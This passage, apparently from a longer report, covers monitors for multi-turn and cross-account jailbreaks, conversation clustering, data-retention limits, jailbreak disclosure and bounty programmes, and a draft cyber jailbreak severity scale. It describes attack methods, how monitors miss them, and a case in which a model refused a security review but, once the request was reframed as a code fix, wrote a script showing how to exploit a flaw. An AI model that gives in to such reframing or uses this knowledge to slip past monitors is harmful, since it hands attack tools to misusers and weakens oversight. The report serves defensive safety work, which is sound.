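Attackers have moved beyond the single-message attacks in JailbreaksOverTime. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a decisive shift toward attacks in which a series of individually harmless messages gradually weakens the model's refusals. No message contains the whole request, so a detector that checks each message separately may miss the attack.

The obvious remedy is to judge the whole conversation, but long conversations take a lot of compute to process. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compresses each message separately. A small second module then tracks how the conversation develops and returns to the detail when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of attacks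 caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The strongest competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false positive rate. The detector's score would be lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer and a smaller share of flags would be correct.

*SpecGuard* criticizes recent conversation detectors for keeping their definition of a violation inside trained weights, prompts or scoring heuristics, where nobody can inspect it. This is a problem for reviewers, who want to know which part of a flagged forty-message conversation broke which rule.

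The idea of judging a series of queries together goes back to research on fooling image classifiers. Someone searching for an input that fools a classifier tends to send long runs of nearly identical queries, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes training a second network to recognise them. Attackers who adapted to such defences could often get round them, as the title of *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) suggests.

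One difficulty is that ordinary users also send similar queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that detecting more attacks this way also produces more false positives, and derived upper limits on the detection rate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also tracks how the classifier's confidence changes over the series. On mixed sequences this cut the false positive rate from 42% to 6%, which is still far too high for a provider with millions of customers.

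In *best-of-N* jailbreaking, an attacker sends a language model hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. A provider that compares an account's recent prompts with each other has a good chance of noticing this.

### Misuse spread over conversations and accounts

Other attackers split a job across separate conversations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-message jailbreaks, concludes that a monitor can't recognise these attacks without linking the sessions, however well it analyses each one.

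*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tests detectors on 336 scenarios made up of attacks split across conversations, ordinary chats and failed attempts. A detector that judged each conversation separately was right in 96% of its flags but missed 55% of the attacks. The paper's own method missed 25%. It starts from an expert-written list of the components that each kind of attack requires. A phishing campaign, for example, needs a form that captures passwords and an email that leads people to it. A language model reads the AI's answers in each conversation and notes which components they supplied. The system then adds these up for each user and flags anyone who has collected a large enough part of an attack.

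The method checks what the user obtained, regardless of which jailbreak produced it or what reason the user gave. It can therefore uncover new exploits, but only when attackers use them for a kind of harm already on the list. Isak and Dressman tested two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker uses only one account.

The rarity of attackers is a problem here too. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the reported scores imply that the method flagged between 3% and 4% of the innocent cases. If it performed the same way on a million users, 100 of them attackers, it would flag about 36,000 innocent users and 75 attackers.

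*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who also spread their work across accounts. It cites a real campaign against thirty targets, in which the attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

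The system pieces together related requests as traffic arrives. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then uses the request's embedding to place it in the nearest group of similar requests from all users. A language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together, but only when the new request scores high or the group contains enough moderately suspicious ones. About 99% of traffic therefore has almost no extra delay.

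Brown and colleagues hid simulated attack campaigns among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system missed 13% to 19% of campaigns at false positive rates between 2.4% and 3.1%, while the ordinary monitor alone missed 25% at 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system missed 34% and the monitor alone missed 45%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. They report that the system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and real attacks may be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. At these false positive rates, the system could choose cases for review but could not sensibly refuse requests by itself.

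Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. Their attempts showed that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. Jailbreak developers reuse variants of a jailbreak from session to session, even after switching accounts, and the variants end up in the same group. This may be the study's most useful result for a provider with a register, because such a group amounts to a new entry with several variants already attached.

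### Summarising and clustering conversations

A list of attack components only helps with harms that somebody thought of in advance. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns nobody had described. A model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. The software then converts the summaries into embeddings and uses them to group similar conversations into clusters. A model titles and describes each cluster, and arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a map, coloured by the share of requests that Claude refused or by safety classifier scores.

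Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that rate ten million would cost roughly $4,900.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude in general, it discards clusters with few accounts and clusters that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study, examines how someone might still extract private information from Clio's output. For safety investigations, Anthropic omits both protections because the purpose is to find the accounts responsible. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

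Clio found several kinds of abuse that a reader of single conversations would probably have missed. Many accounts sent requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though none of the conversations broke a rule. Investigators found that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. A register would store this kind of structure as a template. Heavy traffic from several accounts also led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

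Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its own classifiers. A model rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low ratings suggested false positives, such as advice on CVs and harmless programming questions related to security. The researchers looked for misses in clusters with high ratings and few flags. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A provider can search such clusters for unrecorded exploits. The comparison depends on the model's ratings, which can also be wrong.

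Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's clusters, because a cluster can include people who did nothing wrong. In all the cases above, staff reviewed the conversations before acting. Clio is also poor at finding rare events, since a lone attacker with a new jailbreak leaves too few conversations to form a cluster. Active monitoring suits that case better because it can work from one successful prompt.

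In practice, providers combine these methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that investigators used Clio, account summaries and classifiers together to find and ban several groups. One group ran a recruitment fraud aimed mainly at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and asked Claude to rewrite its poorly written messages so they sounded like a native English speaker's. Many honest people ask for the same thing, so a filter on single requests would have had little evidence of fraud. The fraud could be detected only from what the messages said and how they fitted together.

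### Customers whose conversations the provider does not store

A provider can search past conversations for new exploits only if it has kept them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, don't want another company to hold this material. If OpenAI approves a customer for zero data retention, it leaves that customer's prompts and answers out of the logs, and the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

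Much of the work described above needs stored conversations, so it can't be done under zero data retention. Staff cannot cluster last week's conversations, summarise an account's history, look up when an exploit first appeared or extract a template from a past prompt. Checks that run while the model is handling a request still work, because they don't need a stored copy.

Providers rely more on checks of individual requests when customers have zero data retention. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company does this for models it rates as High or Critical for cyber risk. OpenAI monitors all API customers for suspicious activity and may temporarily withdraw access when that activity passes a threshold. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes partway through the model's answer. These customers may see more wrongful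 blocks, because OpenAI has less opportunity to look at the wider pattern first.

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, so that it can enforce its usage policy. It can therefore count how often an account triggers a classifier, but it cannot read the conversations to find out why. If nine in ten flags are false, as in the example above, the count alone is weak evidence for a ban.

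In June 2026 Anthropic decided this was not enough for its most capable models. Its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to customers who otherwise had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the reason is that espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking become visible only across many requests.

OpenAI took a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction alone, and describes a new system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that only the customer holds. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but not the conversation.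 Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

Anthropic then softened its position in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which proposes a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who keep the data in their own cloud account pay for the storage. They can also choose fully automated review.

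Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer on particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read the content its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing first, which could warn a dishonest one.

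An alert that gives only a category and a severity may justify restricting an account, but it is not enough for a register entry because the wording of the exploit stays with the customer. Under OpenAI's system, customers can investigate alerts in their own records and choose whether to share what they find. The first person to read a new exploit may therefore be an engineer at a bank, and the provider can record the technique only if that engineer reports it.

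## Taking reports from researchers and sharing them between companies

A provider can record a new exploit found by a bank's engineer or a hobbyist only if the finder has somewhere to send it and a reason to do so. Providers need these outside reports because their own testing misses exploits. In July 2026, FAR.AI's low-budget tests found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that by early August a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks.

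### How reports reach a provider

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a year-round scheme run through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Accepted applicants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of Anthropic's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that customers face. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and it alone decides the amount, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported a maximum of $15,000 when the company announced an earlier programme. Anthropic also uses the current programme to test its monitoring, by checking whether its systems noticed attacks that participants later report.

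Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, or the questions or details of the classifiers. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Large numbers of testers may find few universal jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest with eight levels, in which 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two combined several narrower ones.

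In the summer of 2026 Anthropic opened a second HackerOne programme, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with much looser terms. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other companies about it. The programme pays nothing, and FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 above $14,000, so it depends on people who look for jailbreaks for reasons other than payment.

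People who find exploits can also report them directly to a provider. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in its ordinary computer systems, asks people to report separately to every AI company affected. This is practical for a flaw that affects two companies, but a jailbreak that works on most models could require half a dozen reports under different rules.

Government testers also report exploits to providers, often before a model's release, when the provider can still block an exploit before any customer uses it. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does this work. Anthropic has promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for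 a voluntary arrangement giving the government access up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners.

Some people who find jailbreaks post about them on social media. In June 2026 a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak, and the public evidence remained in dispute. A provider should test such claims immediately, even if it doubts them, because attackers can read the posts.

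### From report to reply

Staff should first tell the finder that the report has arrived, since a finder who hears nothing may assume that nobody is working on it and publish. They should then check that the report has enough detail. The rules of Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws are a useful model. The bounty pays nothing for a report if staff cannot reproduce the flaw from it, and each report should cover one flaw unless the finder needs several to show the harm. Testers must also mark their requests with their HackerOne name. A similar marker for jailbreak testing would help investigators avoid banning testers as attackers.

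Staff then try the exploit themselves before adding anything from the report to a classifier's training data, partly because someone could send false reports to corrupt that data. They need to try it enough times, because an exploit that works one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and the provider would then wrongly tell the finder that it doesn't work.

The next check is whether the register already lists the exploit. Suppose a reader tells the publisher of detective novels in June that a crossword clue got the bot to name a murderer, and the register lists that trick as EX-0017, blocked in March. If the reader used the trick this week, the block has failed, and staff should re-open the entry rather than close the report as a duplicate. Bounty programmes for ordinary software usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. A provider that copies this rule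 for jailbreaks gives people little reason to report that an old one works again.

Staff then rate the exploit's severity, which determines how quickly engineers work on a fix. Disagreement over the rating can have serious consequences. Just after Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone.

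Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak was minor because the jailbreak had got past the classifier only within the safety margin. The comparison is good evidence that these answers gave an attacker little that was new, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have enabled on harder tasks, which would need separate tests.

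Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique anyway. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change, so the government didn't have to rely on the company's word. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic has since promised to have a team watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

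Staff should tell the finder whether they reproduced the exploit, whether it was new, how they rated it and why, when the block went live, and when the finder may publish. It also makes sense to ask the finder to attack the new block, because whoever found the first version of the exploit has a good chance of finding the next one.

### The case that disclosure is broken

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most people who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to report it. They have first-hand experience of the reporting system, but their organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI and for governments and would probably gain from rules that favour outside testing. Anthropic has partly answered some of their complaints.

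Few companies accept reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete routes for reporting them only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found. Both claims can be true, because a provider can train a new classifier in days while the weakness in the model itself remains for years. Google therefore has grounds not to promise a permanent repair, but that is a poor reason to refuse reports.

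Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint. Neither form has room to describe how the exploit works, and users can't find out whether anyone read their report.

Published safety grades for AI companies do not capture this difference well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that uses a panel of outside experts to grade AI developers. The panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, although only two of them run jailbreak programmes.

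The second group of complaints concerns NDAs. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a dangerous jailbreak early could help attackers, but they object to finders having to stay silent after the fix. They also think the agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Traditional software disclosure instead used an embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still inform affected parties privately.

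Anthropic's Fable 5 programme addresses this complaint for cyberattacks, since it requires no NDA and lets finders tell other companies. Its biological programme still has the old terms. Biology may justify more secrecy, because the test questions are sensitive and one published method could help someone do irreversible harm. Even so, Anthropic could let finders report their findings in confidence to a government or another affected company.

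Researchers and companies also disagree about severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are. They point out that a company that boasts about withstanding outside tests has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not received any concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Outsiders cannot check such a statement when the reports are confidential. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks and invited criticism, so others can dispute a rating by citing its criteria. The scale it uses to set rewards for biological jailbreaks is still private.

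The critics want companies to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. If companies published their full criteria for biology, though, attackers could learn which details make an answer dangerous and ask for those.

Companies also set their own deadlines for fixes and don't promise to act on any particular finding. Anthropic fixed the Amazon technique quickly, but that is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary reports, because the model was unavailable until the dispute ended. Anthropic generally aims to respond within days to weeks, but a finder couldn't hold it to that.

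Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written warning could later help someone sue them for negligence. As evidence that liability worries companies, they cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony shows a concern about lawsuits, but it is weak evidence of why a particular email went unanswered, since an overworked safety team would also fail to reply.

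Researchers face legal risks because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a provider's usage policy. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne has drafted a "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor", under which companies would offer legal protection to people who test AI systems in good faith. The US Department of Justice stopped seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research four years earlier, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

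### Whether to publish a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He included screenshots as evidence but received only an automated reply. His essay describes the jailbreak in general terms and leaves out the prompt, so readers can't check how well it worked. In the Fable 5 case, Pliny posted material publicly, but the two sides still disagreed about what it proved.

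The case for publishing is strongest when a company does nothing about a report. Publicity can force it to fix the weakness and can warn other providers whose models share it. Publishing also shows governments how well safeguards work, which they can't learn from a company that keeps every finding secret. Researchers get credit, and other people can check their claims. Without legitimate ways to publish or be paid, some people who find exploits will post the method in frustration or sell it.

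If a researcher publishes a working prompt, anyone who reads it can use it until the provider blocks it. Even after that, the same prompt may still work on another company's model or on a model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic repeats the view, long held among security specialists, that publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This argument applies less well to hosted models, because customers can't install a fix or switch off the affected program as they can with software. Telling the provider privately therefore brings most of the benefit with little of the risk.

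A finder can get many of the benefits of full publication by withholding the prompt and publishing the date, the model, the kind of harm, the company's response and how long it took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar arrangement, in which NDAs would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed. Publishing the technique could also raise the company's severity rating. Anthropic's draft scale, for example, gives a technique a zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret.

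### What companies can tell each other

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains how it works. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

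- Vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. They can train safeguards on it, test their models, look for the same attackers or prepare for an emergency. They may not use it to improve a product in other ways. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law.

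The Forum distinguishes this voluntary exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government body after a defined event, and from incident response, the work of containing the damage. It warns that companies would share less if sharing a finding with competitors could trigger a duty to report it. Companies may also share too much and overwhelm staff at other companies with findings that lack context or priority. A register entry with a template, trial counts and model versions would avoid much of that problem.

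The agreement does not list the fields of a register, but its categories and general legal principles suggest how far each part can travel.

| Part of a register entry | Can a company share it with another? |
|---|---|
| Exploit template, variants and trial results | Yes, as a vulnerability, with limits on use |
| Made-up examples for training a classifier | Yes, for safety purposes |
| Technical traces of an attack | Yes, as threat information, after removing unrelated personal data |
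| Identity of a suspected attacker | Possibly; the agreement mentions threat actors, but privacy law requires a lawful basis |
| Customers' conversations | Rarely in full; privacy law and contracts with customers restrict it |
| Customer lists, prices and release plans | No; they fall outside the agreement and raise competition concerns |

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share information about cyber threats. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The law deals with threats to computer systems, so it may not cover a jailbreak that extracts biological information.

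It is hard to tell how much the companies share. In November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. The Forum now says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its paper gives no count of jailbreaks shared or resulting blocks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to publish how much they use the channel. SpaceXAI is not a member, although the Forum says it wants to include more companies.

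The two critics would go further and set up an independent organisation to take reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward funded by the companies, and report how long each fix took. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, already sends submissions into the center's process, but companies don't have to respond. A single organisation would save finders from filing the same report six times. But it would also be a central store of unpatched flaws, which Longpre and colleagues warn attracts attackers.

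### The US clearinghouse

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It directed the Treasury and other departments to coordinate the search for them, check the findings and help distribute patches, in voluntary collaboration with industry. That part of the order doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the flaw should be reported to the clearinghouse, while the model provider records the jailbreak in its own register.

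The government launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and the White House said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that officials hadn't said which agency would run daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data.

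The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle. It works inside VINCE, the platform at Carnegie Mellon that CISA already uses to coordinate software disclosures, and helps staff check incoming reports and remove duplicates. Companies still use the existing channels for ordinary disclosures and for active attacks.

It is unclear whether companies will be willing to take part. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said the government had given little detail about what protection companies would get for reporting voluntarily. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*, the lawyer Avi Gesser warned against sharing sensitive flaws without knowing who will see them and what they can do with the data.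 In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts interviewed thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first.

Anthropic has agreed to take part. Separately, it has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. For now, the US government learns about jailbreaks mostly through company commitments like these and CAISI's own tests.

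### Whether companies share bans

The Forum's paper doesn't mention a shared list of banned users, although one would be appealing because a person banned by one company can try another. Members may tell each other about possible attackers and use the information to build profiles of them, but each company makes its own decisions about its customers.

Companies have good reasons not to copy each other's bans automatically. Suppose six companies each ban 1,000 accounts a month and 5% of the bans are mistakes, for a total of 300 wrongful bans a month. If every company automatically copied the others' bans, those 300 people would lose access to all six services, making 1,800 wrongful exclusions. Each person would then have to appeal to six companies, five of which had never seen the evidence. The companies also have different rules, so conduct that leads to a ban at one may be acceptable at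 another.

Sharing also faces legal obstacles. The GDPR's limits on using personal data, and its stricter rules on accusations of crime, also apply when one company passes a customer's name to another. Competition authorities may object if rivals agree not to serve someone.

Companies can avoid most of these problems by sharing leads instead of bans. One company describes the technique and the technical traces of an attack, and the others search their own records for the same traces. Any company that finds them investigates and decides for itself whether to ban anyone. Anthropic's published threat reports can serve the same purpose for companies outside the Forum, though attackers may have changed their methods by the time a report appears.

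## Rating how serious an exploit is

A provider with forty open entries in its register cannot fix them all in the same week, so staff use a severity rating to decide which to fix first and how quickly. The rating also helps them decide how many harmless requests they will let a new block refuse, and whether to tell only the engineers on duty or also other companies and the government.

A count of exploits cannot replace a severity rating. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that such results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He is right, but his point also favors Google, and outsiders can check it only against a severity scale that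 both sides accept. In June 2026 the industry had no such scale, and a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public, so anyone who got past its safeguards might gain access to some of the abilities reserved for those partners.

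Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Techzine's description relies on Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security and says she is the only outside expert to have read the researchers' report. The researchers gave the model code that contained publicly catalogued flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they asked it to simply fix the code instead, it did, and after a few more steps it wrote test scripts. Anthropic says that in one case the model's code demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

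On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the government acted after it learned of the Amazon report. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the government's concern as national security, since jailbreaking a leading model could give attack tools to people who would misuse them. Officials also had reason to worry about the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* quotes a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency within hours.

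Anthropic responded by testing weaker models, and several found the same flaws. All eight models that it asked to write the demonstration succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

Moussouris goes further and says no jailbreak occurred. Security staff find, fix and test flaws every day, and she argues that making models worse at this would harm defenders. She also thinks the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, because it did not cover Chinese models or models with downloadable weights. She spent four years in the expert group that renegotiated an international agreement on exporting dual-use software. More than a hundred security leaders joined her in an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions.

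Whether the testers jailbroke Fable 5 depends on whether its first refusal was correct. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk dual use, and Fable 5 refuses many such requests only as a safety margin. If the refusal was a false positive, the testers just got around a mistake, as Moussouris suggests. But Anthropic classes writing exploits for software flaws as high-risk dual use, which it intends to block, and a script that triggers a flaw to check a repair also shows how to exploit the flaw. "Minor jailbreak" therefore seems a fairer description than "no jailbreak".

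Anthropic had a strong interest in that low rating because it could not sell either model while the controls lasted. Anthropic also ran the tests on weaker models itself, so Moussouris's reading is the best outside support for the rating.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by the company's own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That claim matters more than the block rate, because attackers can retry. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

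Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model's restrictions. If Anthropic's assessment is right, the classifier flags more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests in order to block a technique that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic probably added it because of government pressure, since the severity of the jailbreak doesn't explain the choice well.

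The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Days later Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had been working with its Glasswing partners. Raters score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the outputs don't work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones.
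- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score.

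The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however famous or easy it is.

The total sets a minimum level, which raters may raise but not lower. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another open one.

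Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have rated high, because the example assumes no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

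Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means four, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as sixteen CJS-2 jailbreaks, so the average level is a poor way to judge a provider's safeguards.

Anthropic says it will match its response to a jailbreak's severity. Only its promise of immediate protections against the worst jailbreaks is tied to the top of the scale, and it doesn't specify a level for its promise to notify the government of "significant" ones. A provider adopting the scale would need a fuller schedule of responses, perhaps like this one, in which only the immediate protections at CJS-4 come from Anthropic.

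| Level | Name | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational | Record it and retest it on the next model |
| CJS-1 | Low | Add examples to the next routine classifier update |
| CJS-2 | Medium | Build a block within weeks, if it refuses few harmless requests |
| CJS-3 | High | Build a block within days, search stored conversations for earlier use, and tell other companies and the government |
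| CJS-4 | Critical | Deploy preliminary protections at once, accept many wrongful refusals, and tell the government the same day |

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

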